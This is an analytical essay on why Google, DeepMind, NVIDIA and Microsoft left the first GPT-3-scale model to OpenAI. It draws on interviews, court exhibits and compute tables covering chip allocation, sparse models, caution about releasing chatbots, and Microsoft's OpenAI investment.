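David Luan led engineering at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 podcast interview, he blamed the "Brain Credit Marketplace" at Google Brain, the company's main AI research group. Every researcher had a credit, and supply and demand determined how many chips it bought. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run their own jobs.

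Luan thought Google should have given half of its TPUs to Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, who was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. He said Google would then have "destroyed" OpenAI. While his team was scaling up GPT-3, Luan woke up every day worried that Shazeer would do it first.

Shazeer described the same system to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Everyone had one credit, and people could pool them. He compared the system to a universal basic income and defended it. When managers hand out chips, he argued, every group has a reason to report that its project is going well, and nobody has a reason to drop one that isn't. Google has since allocated chips for Gemini, its current family of models, mostly from the top down. Shazeer said this had brought more collaboration and fewer cases of five groups building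 the same thing. He was one of Gemini's leaders at Google when he said this. He has since left for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

The credit market existed, according to two people who disagree about its merits. It is less certain that it stopped Google from training a GPT-3. Luan was at OpenAI during the relevant months, and he inferred the market's effect in that period from seeing it at work at Google after GPT-3. He had left Google by January 2022, when he started his own company.

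Google's large training runs are a better test, but the evidence from them is mixed. Meena occupied 2,048 TPU cores for a month. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, who published their GShard paper in June 2020, then trained a dense translation model with 2.3 billion parameters on the same number of cores for six weeks. They trained it only as a baseline for their main model. The table converts these runs into core-years, where one core-year is one TPU core running for a year.

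| Training run | TPU v3 cores | Days | Core-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 1,024 | 20 | 56 |
| Meena | 2,048 | 30 | 168 |
| Dense translation model | 2,048 | 42 | 236 |
| All three | | | 460 |
| GPT-3, at Meena's speed | 2,048 | 84 | 471 |

By the middle of 2020, Google had used almost as much chip time on these three models as GPT-3 would have needed. This supports Luan's claim that the chips were there and that Google never concentrated them on one large model. But a single team could also hold 2,048 cores for half as long as GPT-3 would have required, just to train a comparison model. The credit market therefore made a giant run hard to arrange, but still possible if enough colleagues thought the result would be worth their credits.

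Yi Tay, who joined Google at the end of 2019, gives a researcher's view of the company in Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*. He says some projects were organised from above, while others were a researcher's own, run on whatever compute that person had. Tay's own projects included UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that he began tinkering with over the Christmas break of 2021. By then, a personal project at Google could be larger than Turing-NLG. PaLM, 27 times larger than UL2, was a broader effort.

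### A preference for sparse models

Luan's remedy assumes that Shazeer would have used half of Google's TPUs to build something like GPT-3. His published work makes that doubtful.

Shazeer could have built a dense model. In November 2018, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, he and colleagues used their Mesh-TensorFlow software to train transformers with up to 5 billion parameters, including models that predicted text from left to right. But he had already led work on a sparse language model with up to 137 billion parameters, published in January 2017. He later co-wrote the papers on GShard and its successor, the Switch Transformer, both also sparse.

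In a sparse transformer of this type, some layers have many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the one or two with the highest scores. If a layer has 2,048 experts and each token uses two, the layer stores about a thousand times as many expert parameters as it uses for each token. This design requires more memory, since the processors must hold every expert, and more communication, since each token must be sent to whichever processor holds its chosen expert.

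Google trained GShard in April 2020, a month before OpenAI published GPT-3. It had 600 billion parameters and translated 100 languages into English. According to Patterson and colleagues, each token used about 0.25% of the parameters, or roughly 1.5 billion. Training took about 1.3 × 10²² operations, 4% of GPT-3's total, although GShard had more than three times as many parameters.

The GShard paper gave Google's researchers a good reason to avoid dense models. Lepikhin and colleagues used BLEU, a score for translation quality, to measure how much each model improved on separate systems for each language pair.

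| Model | Parameters | Average gain in BLEU | Core-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard (sparse) | 600 billion | 13.5 | 22 |
| Dense comparison model | 2.3 billion | 6.1 | 236 |

The dense model took more than ten times as much compute to train and gained less than half as many points. Someone who had just seen these results would have needed a strong argument for using 471 core-years to train a dense model.

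The comparison was limited because translation has an enormous supply of matched sentences, and the experiment did not test whether a sparse model could do a new task from a few examples. Sparse models were also hard to train. The team tried one with a trillion parameters, but ran into numerical instability and left out its results.

Still, Google's preference for sparse models was reasoned, and it is one of the few explanations supported by documents from the time. It explains why Google's largest models in 2020 were sparse, but not what they were built for, because a lab can also train a sparse model to predict the next token of ordinary text and then prompt it with examples. Google did this with GLaM, a sparse model with 1.2 trillion parameters that it announced in December 2021. Du and colleagues reported that GLaM had better average zero-shot and one-shot results than GPT-3 on 29 tasks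 and took about a third of the energy to train.

So Google's favourite technique, mixture of experts, could have produced a rival to GPT-3 in 2020 if anyone had used it for the same purpose. GShard translated sentences. The Switch Transformer learned to fill in blanks, as T5 had, and its developers tested it mainly after fine-tuning. This fits Tay's account to Latent Space that when he arrived, transformer research mostly meant machine translation and perplexity, and much of the work around him involved fine-tuning models like T5 or BERT. He thinks few-shot learning became a research topic only with GPT-3.

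### What an answer would have cost

Sparse models also appeal to a company with a search engine because they use less computation per word than dense models of the same size. The T5 team had warned in 2019 that larger models need more computation each time someone uses them, which mattered to Google because it had so many users.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. A dense model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, so GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹. An answer of 100 tokens takes 3.5 × 10¹³. In Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), a recorded conversation with Google's co-founder, the president of Stanford put Google's traffic at 10 million searches a minute. Suppose that Google had wanted to answer only a tenth as many:

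(1,000,000 / 60) × 3.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

This would have occupied about 14,000 of Google's chips at the speed they reached while training Meena, more than 13 times as many as that training run used. The real number would have been higher, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

This is a strong reason not to use GPT-3 in Google Search in 2020, but a weaker reason not to train it. A lab can learn from a model it never offers to the public, use it to train a smaller one, or sell access to a few customers, as OpenAI began to do in June 2020.

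Google's own history also counts against the explanation, because the company had once built an impractical model first and worked out how to run it afterwards. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, told Patel about a translation system from around 2007 that used statistics from 2 trillion words. The team had built it for a competition and won, but it took 12 hours to translate a sentence, so nobody thought it could become a product. Dean then spent two or three months redesigning how the system stored and looked up its data, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second.

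### The chatbot that stayed inside

The best-known explanation is that Google was too cautious. It rests mainly on a Wall Street Journal report of March 2023, which also appeared on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Daniel De Freitas, who published the Meena paper under the name Daniel Adiwardana, had started Meena as a side project. His team wanted to release the chatbot, even in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020.

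This is the best-supported part of the story, because Nemade is named and had direct knowledge. The rest comes largely from unnamed people. They told the Journal that De Freitas and Shazeer, who had joined the project after Meena, pushed Google to let outside researchers try Meena's successor, LaMDA, to build it into the Google Assistant and to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives did not go ahead with a public demonstration. When the two men prepared to leave, chief executive Sundar Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, a chatbot company.

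Shazeer predicted in a memo that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. He wrote the memo at the time, but the public knows its contents only from what people familiar with it told the Wall Street Journal.

Google's executives have acknowledged the caution. Brin said at Stanford that Google had been "too scared" because "chatbots say dumb things". A spokesman told the Journal that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that is safe for daily use. Dean similarly told Patel in 2025 that Google had judged chatbots by the standards of a search engine, which should be right every time, but these models made things up and sometimes said offensive things. Google employees enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic, but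 Dean said the company had not quite appreciated how useful such models would be for requests nobody would type into a search engine, such as help with a note to a vet.

These reasons explain why Google did not let the public talk to Meena, but not why it did not train a larger model, since Meena had already been trained when Google refused to release it. Google later trained LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, while it was still unwilling to release a chatbot. OpenAI similarly held back the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then trained a model a hundred times larger.

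Caution may have had an indirect effect. A company that expects to keep a model to itself expects to earn less from it and can't see what outsiders would do with it. 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023) reports that Google hoped to use LaMDA in Assistant, Search and Workspace, its office software, when it announced the model in May 2021. All three were existing products, and the last use Dean mentioned would have suited only one of them. If Google's leaders saw a language model mainly as a way to improve existing products, they would have undervalued a general one.

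### What Google's leaders believed

The writer Gwern offered the earliest diagnosis, arguing within months of GPT-3's release that Google Brain and DeepMind had no secret model of that size because they did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI's leaders did. In Gwern's view, Google Brain was too practical and short-term in its focus for such expensive speculation. It would build something like GShard mostly because it could expect to use it in Google Translate.

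Gwern's judgement is valuable because it dates from the time, but he was an outsider inferring motives from publications. His prediction appears to have been right, since no account from inside Google mentions a hidden GPT-3.

Five years later Brin conceded much of the point. In Stanford eCorner's recording, he said Google had "underinvested" after publishing the transformer paper in 2017, had not taken the invention very seriously, and had not necessarily put money into scaling up the compute. As a founder he has little reason to exaggerate the company's mistakes, although they are easier to admit once the company has caught up. He had given up his executive post in December 2019, so he is a better witness to Google's priorities before Meena than to its decisions in 2020.

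In the same conversation Brin said that Google had long invested heavily in data centres and had begun designing its own AI chips about 12 years earlier. The underinvestment he describes was therefore in one use of this hardware. Even in 2025 he thought that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute over the past decade.

Google did see value in scale. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Dean recalled the saying "bigger model, more data, better results" and said it had been more or less true for 12 to 15 years. He had acted on it in the early days of Google Brain, when his team used 16,000 processor cores to train an image network about 50 times larger than any before it. One of the network's artificial neurons learned to respond to cats without being told what a cat was. T5 and GShard came out of the same tradition.

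Shazeer believed more strongly in scaling. Slides for a talk by Shazeer (2025) at the Hot Chips conference go from his early work on Mesh-TensorFlow to the headings "Flash-forward to 2025" and "I Told You So", though a slide made in 2025 is poor evidence of what he told anyone in 2018. Łukasz Kaiser, who invented the transformer with him, has recalled that around 2017 Shazeer proposed replacing Google's whole search index with one huge transformer, an idea that even Kaiser thought was ridiculous.

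These accounts are easier to reconcile if people believed in scaling to different degrees. Many people at Google thought a larger model would do better at translation or question answering, and they were willing to fund larger models one project at a time. Giving one project the chips of twenty required a much stronger belief, that a single model trained on ordinary text would become useful for almost everything. The people who believed this at OpenAI controlled the budget, while Shazeer, who believed it at Google, had to bargain for chips like everyone else, on Luan's account.

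### DeepMind's other programme

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was a separate organisation with its own leaders and idea of how to reach general intelligence. Its successes by 2020 were systems for defined problems, such as AlphaGo for playing Go and AlphaFold for predicting protein shapes. Gwern thought that its co-founder Demis Hassabis expected to rebuild the abilities of the human brain by inventing each module separately.

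Jonathan Godwin, who used to work at DeepMind, gives a fuller explanation in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written after ChatGPT appeared. Nobody could say in advance how good a language model had to be to count as a success, whereas a Go program could aim to beat the world champion. DeepMind also measured itself by papers in elite journals, and reviewers tend to dismiss a larger version of a known design as mere engineering. Few of GPT-3's creators had the long academic publication records that DeepMind looked for. The project also risked a large part of an organisation's money and time, and in 2019 OpenAI had more to prove than DeepMind did.

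Godwin says that DeepMind had the skill and the resources. He is describing a culture from memory and cites no particular decision, but his account can be tested. If DeepMind lacked only a reason to think that the project would succeed, it should have moved quickly once GPT-3 provided one.

Google's subsidiary DeepMind did train a model on the scale of GPT-3, but not first. Rae and colleagues report that DeepMind trained Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The preparations must have started earlier. DeepMind did not announce the model until December 2021.

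### The models that followed

Google itself took longer to build a dense model larger than GPT-3. The table lists the main large language models from both laboratories. Patterson and colleagues measured the compute for the first two, and Thoppilan and colleagues reported LaMDA's. The other figures come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters that each token uses.

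| Model | Laboratory | Made public | Parameters | Design | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion | Sparse | 0.04 |
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Sparse | 0.26 |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion | Dense | 1.1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Dense | 1.6 |
| GLaM | Google | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | Sparse | 1.1 |
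| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | Dense | 8 |

LaMDA is the best evidence that Google did not need new hardware to train a model with as much compute as GPT-3. Google trained LaMDA for 58 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, the same type and number that had trained Meena in December 2019, and used slightly more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Better software let each chip do about 64% more useful work per second than it had for Meena. This would have shortened a GPT-3 run on those chips from 84 days to 51, but even an 84-day run had been feasible.

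Google could hardly have trained PaLM in 2019, because Chowdhery and colleagues used 6,144 next-generation chips and a new system for coordinating them. But PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so this is weak evidence about whether Google could have matched GPT-3.

Jakob Uszkoreit, another inventor of the transformer, went further in 2024, saying that Google could realistically have had GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020 and that the harder question was why it had done nothing with what it had seen. As far as is known, Uszkoreit had no part in the budget decisions, but LaMDA and Gopher support his claim that Google was able to build such a model.

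A laboratory that follows, however, has an easier task than the one that goes first. OpenAI's paper gave the learning rates, batch sizes and mixture of training text for eight models, which spared others some trial and error. It also removed the fear of spending months on a model that turned out to be useless. This change in belief probably mattered much more than the gain in ability, because Google and DeepMind already had experienced engineers and could have found suitable settings with smaller models.

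If doubt about scaling had been the only obstacle, though, GPT-3 should have removed it for everyone in May 2020. DeepMind reacted within months, but Google did not publish PaLM for nearly two years. Publication dates exaggerate the gap, since DeepMind published Gopher a year after training it. Google also trained other large models in the meantime, but the Switch Transformer, trained in October 2020, was another sparse model that filled in blanks, and LaMDA, trained some time later, was a chatbot. Google was still giving its largest training runs to separate projects with different aims after OpenAI had shown what one general model could do.

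This is the period when Luan was at Google, so his account of researchers bargaining for credits is stronger evidence about why Google was slow to respond to GPT-3 than about why it did not build a similar model first.

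## Why did NVIDIA and Microsoft not train such a model themselves?

NVIDIA and Microsoft left GPT-3 to OpenAI for different reasons than Google, where anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to compete with colleagues for chips. NVIDIA had started Megatron-LM to show that its processors could train large transformers, and it would sell processors to whoever trained the next one. Microsoft's leaders decided in 2019 that their own teams were years behind Google, and they paid OpenAI to do the work on Microsoft's machines. The evidence about Microsoft is much better because two court cases made its executives' emails public, while the evidence about NVIDIA comes mostly from interviews with one of its research leaders.

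### What Megatron was for

In January 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, who heads applied deep learning research at NVIDIA and co-wrote the Megatron-LM paper, described the project's origin in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. He recalled that when the transformer appeared in 2017, some companies said, even in official blog posts, that only hardware from makers other than NVIDIA could train such models. He wanted to prove them wrong by splitting a very large transformer across many NVIDIA processors connected by fast links. He did not name the companies, but Google already had its TPU, and by his count about ten firms were working on competitors to NVIDIA's GPUs in 2016.

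Statements from the time fit this account, and they also show that the team thought larger models were more useful. In August 2019 Catanzaro said that language models become "a lot more useful" as they grow and train on more data, and that Megatron's goal was "to train the biggest, baddest Transformers out there" (AIwire, 2019). At the same time, NVIDIA demonstrated that one of its cheaper processors, the T4, could run a small BERT model on a question-answering test in 2.2 milliseconds, when many real-time applications allow ten. In a March 2020 talk, Raul Puri, a member of the team, introduced Megatron as a framework for training the world's largest language models, that is, as software for other people to use.

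Catanzaro and his colleagues don't seem to have explained publicly why they stopped at 8.3 billion parameters. Memory can't be the whole reason, since they put the limit of a single large server at about 16 billion. Time can't be the whole reason either, since training a model twice the size on the same amount of text would have kept their 512 processors busy for roughly 18 days instead of nine. The simplest explanation is that 8.3 billion was enough to give NVIDIA the largest transformer language model anyone had announced and a training run efficient enough to advertise. A model above 16 billion parameters would have needed new software and more processors, and would have demonstrated the same thing about the hardware.

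### A sensible division of labour?

Catanzaro told Interconnects that NVIDIA's business depends on its systems, while some other organisations depend on a model. In 2019 NVIDIA had no search engine or office software for a giant language model to improve. It had a reason to publish Megatron's code, though, because a lab that adopted it could train larger models and would need more NVIDIA processors to do so. Microsoft was using the code within six months. By 2021 other companies and organisations had also trained large models with it, according to NVIDIA's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing*.

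OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100s. NVIDIA had supplied the processors for the most ambitious language model of 2020 without paying for failed experiments or offering a product that competed with its customers' own. For a company that works with nearly every AI developer, that is a strong argument against training such a model itself.

The best argument that NVIDIA missed a chance comes from Catanzaro's reasons for building models now. NVIDIA builds Nemotron, its current family of open models, mainly to learn what hardware to make. The numerical precision used in training, or the choice between a dense and a sparse model, can change how NVIDIA should design its chips and networks. NVIDIA can't just ask its customers, he said, because they spend so much on finding the answers that they keep them secret. About 500 people now work more or less full-time on Nemotron, and in June 2024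 NVIDIA released a version with 340 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-3.

Much of this reasoning, if it is sound in 2026, also applied in 2019. By training a model in the hundred-billion-parameter range, NVIDIA would have learned early what training across hundreds of servers requires. It might also have learned that customers would want to run one huge model for many tasks, which places different demands on hardware than running a small BERT quickly.

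NVIDIA's structure may also have been an obstacle. Catanzaro describes a decentralised company of "volunteers", where several groups would start overlapping projects and each would need its own GPUs. He said it took NVIDIA some time to see that its model-builders had to combine their efforts. He was talking about Nemotron, so this is only indirect evidence about 2019. But even with three times as many processors as Megatron-LM used, a run of GPT-3's size would have taken three or four months instead of nine days, and a company organised like that would have found it hard to reserve so many processors for so long.

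On balance, the division of labour looks reasonable given what NVIDIA knew at the time. NVIDIA lost few sales by letting OpenAI go first, but it missed out on early knowledge of how such models behave. Its spending on Nemotron suggests that it now values that knowledge more than it did then.

### Six months to copy BERT

Microsoft's case is harder to explain because the group that built Turing-NLG and the executives who dealt with OpenAI were making different decisions. The group, Project Turing, wanted language models for tasks such as answering search questions and summarising documents. The executives were worried about the whole company's ability to train large models.

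Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, set out that worry in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), an email he sent on 12 June to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024) reported in Fortune that it runs to four pages, and redactions cover most of them.

Scott admitted that he had been dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed at playing games. "That was a mistake", he wrote. He changed his mind when they used the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. He gave the example of the larger version of BERT, which Microsoft needed about six months to train, even though Google had published the design, because Microsoft's infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at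 least six months before that, so Scott estimated that it had gained a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones.

Scott could see the results in Google's products. BERT-like models had raised Google Search's score on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were "getting scarily good". Microsoft had very able people in Bing, its search engine, and in its vision and speech teams. But the core deep learning group within each team was very small and had constrained ambitions. Even with more resources, these groups would have to learn how to work at a larger scale. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

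Eight months later Project Turing announced a model fifty times the size of that BERT and larger than any dense language model Google had published. Scott's estimate therefore looks too pessimistic if we compare parameters. Microsoft had caught up quickly with the help of its own ZeRO software and the Megatron code, which NVIDIA had released in the meantime. His estimate holds up better if we compare computation, since Google had just used about seven times as much to train Meena as Microsoft used to train Turing-NLG.

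Scott was also arguing for spending a great deal of money, so he had reason to stress the gap. Nadella forwarded the email the same day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this", referring to an investment in OpenAI.

### From refusal to a billion dollars

Microsoft had turned OpenAI down before. The evidence for this comes mainly from exhibits in Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused it of abandoning its non-profit mission. Microsoft was a co-defendant. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents. Musk's lawyers had chosen the latest batch to support his claims, so the record is partial.

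In 2016 Microsoft persuaded OpenAI to leave Amazon's cloud service by offering it computing worth $50 million over three years. An internal presentation mentioned a "halo effect" for the GPUs that Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, was about to offer. The next year OpenAI asked for far more, 10,000 servers with the latest NVIDIA GPUs, to train a system that could beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the publicity would help Azure but told Nadella that the deal was too expensive to consider. OpenAI went to Google for the Dota project.

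By January 2018 Microsoft's executives had become openly unenthusiastic about OpenAI. Scott complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Nadella was more interested, but he objected that Microsoft was just renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing for its own work, according to emails quoted by PC Gamer. OpenAI wanted another $35–50 million in Azure credits, and the Xbox games team liked the idea of working with OpenAI but would not pay.

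Eighteen months later, in June 2019, the same executives, Scott and Hood, sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo requesting $1 billion for OpenAI, at least twenty times the earlier sum. GeekWire reported on the memo when it became an exhibit at the trial. Scott warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He wrote that gaps in experience and talent would make Microsoft's own programme "time-consuming and risky". He also argued that Microsoft needed a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer so demanding that serving it would show Microsoft what it had to build. Google had such customers in its own research labs.

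Gates disagreed. In a deposition, Nadella recalled him "wanting us to just do our own". This is the closest the documents come to a proposal that Microsoft should build something like GPT-3 itself. The company's leaders considered it and decided against it.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the investment in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, that the companies would develop supercomputing technology together, and that Microsoft would be the preferred partner for selling the results. According to the court documents, Microsoft also received exclusive cloud rights, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest a second billion dollars. Within six months, the companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

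Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI was at least a hundred times the cost of a final training run for GPT-3, which would have been perhaps $5 million to $10 million at cloud prices. Microsoft was paying for people who already knew how to use a very large machine, and for the experience of building one for them. It plainly did not hand the work to OpenAI to save money on computing.

### Did Microsoft make the bet through OpenAI?

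There is a good case that Microsoft did back scaling, by paying OpenAI to test it. Nadella said in his deposition that he and Scott drove the decision because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models, the GPT line, was more promising than the alternatives. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, recounts from the trial that OpenAI had told Microsoft its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing, which is the central claim of scaling. Scott told the jury that most people at Microsoft had been "very skeptical" that such claims would come true.

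Nadella also testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. He called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was in effect "outsourcing" much of the development of its core intellectual property. If Microsoft was already diverting computing in 2019, that explains why it trained Turing-NLG on only 256 GPUs even though it supplied the machines for GPT-3. But Nadella was testifying in 2026 about a partnership that included several later and larger investments, and it isn't clear which investment he meant.

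The objection is that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 to gain a cloud customer and a partner, with no particular model in mind. Hood's emails support this, since she expected Azure revenue to far exceed the capped return on the investment. The board memo also treats OpenAI as a demanding customer when it refers to a frontier workload, and a system for playing Dota could have been that workload just as well as a language model.

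The dates also support the objection. When the companies announced the deal, OpenAI's largest published language model was GPT-2, and OpenAI didn't publish its scaling-law paper until six months later. The unredacted parts of Scott's email mention BERT but not GPT-2, and praise the ambition of DeepMind and Google Brain as well as OpenAI's. The statements that Microsoft chose the GPT line come from its executives, who made them while the company faced a lawsuit and after ChatGPT had made the choice look good. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Nadella told the jury the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". The verdict doesn't help settle what the risk was, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on the merits.

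The cloud-customer explanation is too weak on its own. OpenAI had been a prestigious customer that wanted a huge number of GPUs in 2017 and 2018, and Microsoft had refused to pay for more of them. By June 2019, however, Google's language models were improving its products, and Microsoft had struggled to copy one of those models. The new terms would also give Microsoft rights to the technology and a role in building the machine.

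The documents from 2019 therefore suggest that Microsoft was betting on training at very large scale, and that language models were the main reason for urgency. They do not show that anyone at Microsoft had a 175-billion-parameter model in mind. OpenAI decided to train a model of that size, and used a computer that Microsoft had agreed to build before anyone had published evidence that such a model would be worth training. So Turing-NLG is a poor guide to how much Microsoft as a company was willing to risk on scale.

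### The 530-billion-parameter model

In October 2021, 17 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, NVIDIA and Microsoft announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model they had built together. It had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) lists 15 collections of text and how many times training went through each. Together these come to about 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3 was trained on.

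| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 19 |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 157 billion | 9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

The two companies had enlarged the model without a matching increase in text, as Microsoft had with Turing-NLG. For a model of this size, OpenAI's scaling law would predict a loss about 8% lower than GPT-3's if text were unlimited, but its formula for limited text predicts a loss only about 3% lower. The 3% estimate is a long extrapolation from much smaller models, but it may help explain why the new model beat GPT-3 on LAMBADA by less than a point.

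By then hardware was no obstacle for NVIDIA. Its Selene supercomputer had 4,480 of the company's newer A100 processors, and NVIDIA calculated in 2021 that 1,024 A100s could train a model of GPT-3's size in just over a month. The 530-billion-parameter model needed over 10 terabytes of memory before counting activations. Smith and colleagues spread each copy of the model over 280 processors, using tensor parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism across 35 servers. At the speed they measured on 3,360 processors, training on 270 billion tokens would take about five weeks, if that speed accounts for recomputing activations.

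Smith and colleagues wrote that improvements from increasing model size had "compelled" them to continue the trend, and they cited GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from its prompt. They tested their own model with no examples, one example and several, which neither company had reported doing with its 2019–20 models. But their paper describes the training system before the model, and they hoped their work would help others build infrastructure for large-scale training. Microsoft's announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, likewise described a research collaboration to "further parallelize and optimize the training of very large AI models".

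Catanzaro's expectations had grown much faster than the models. In a talk that AIwire (2021) reported around the time of the announcement, he said the field was on track for single models with 100 trillion parameters by 2023, and training one might cost as much as $1 billion. Such a model would have been almost 190 times the size of the one his team had just built, and no lab is known to have trained one by 2023.

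Microsoft had little commercial need for a second giant model in 2021 because it had held an exclusive licence to GPT-3 since September 2020. Its researchers worked on one anyway and trained it on NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer. This is at least consistent with Nadella's testimony that Microsoft could not build a second supercomputer for its own teams.
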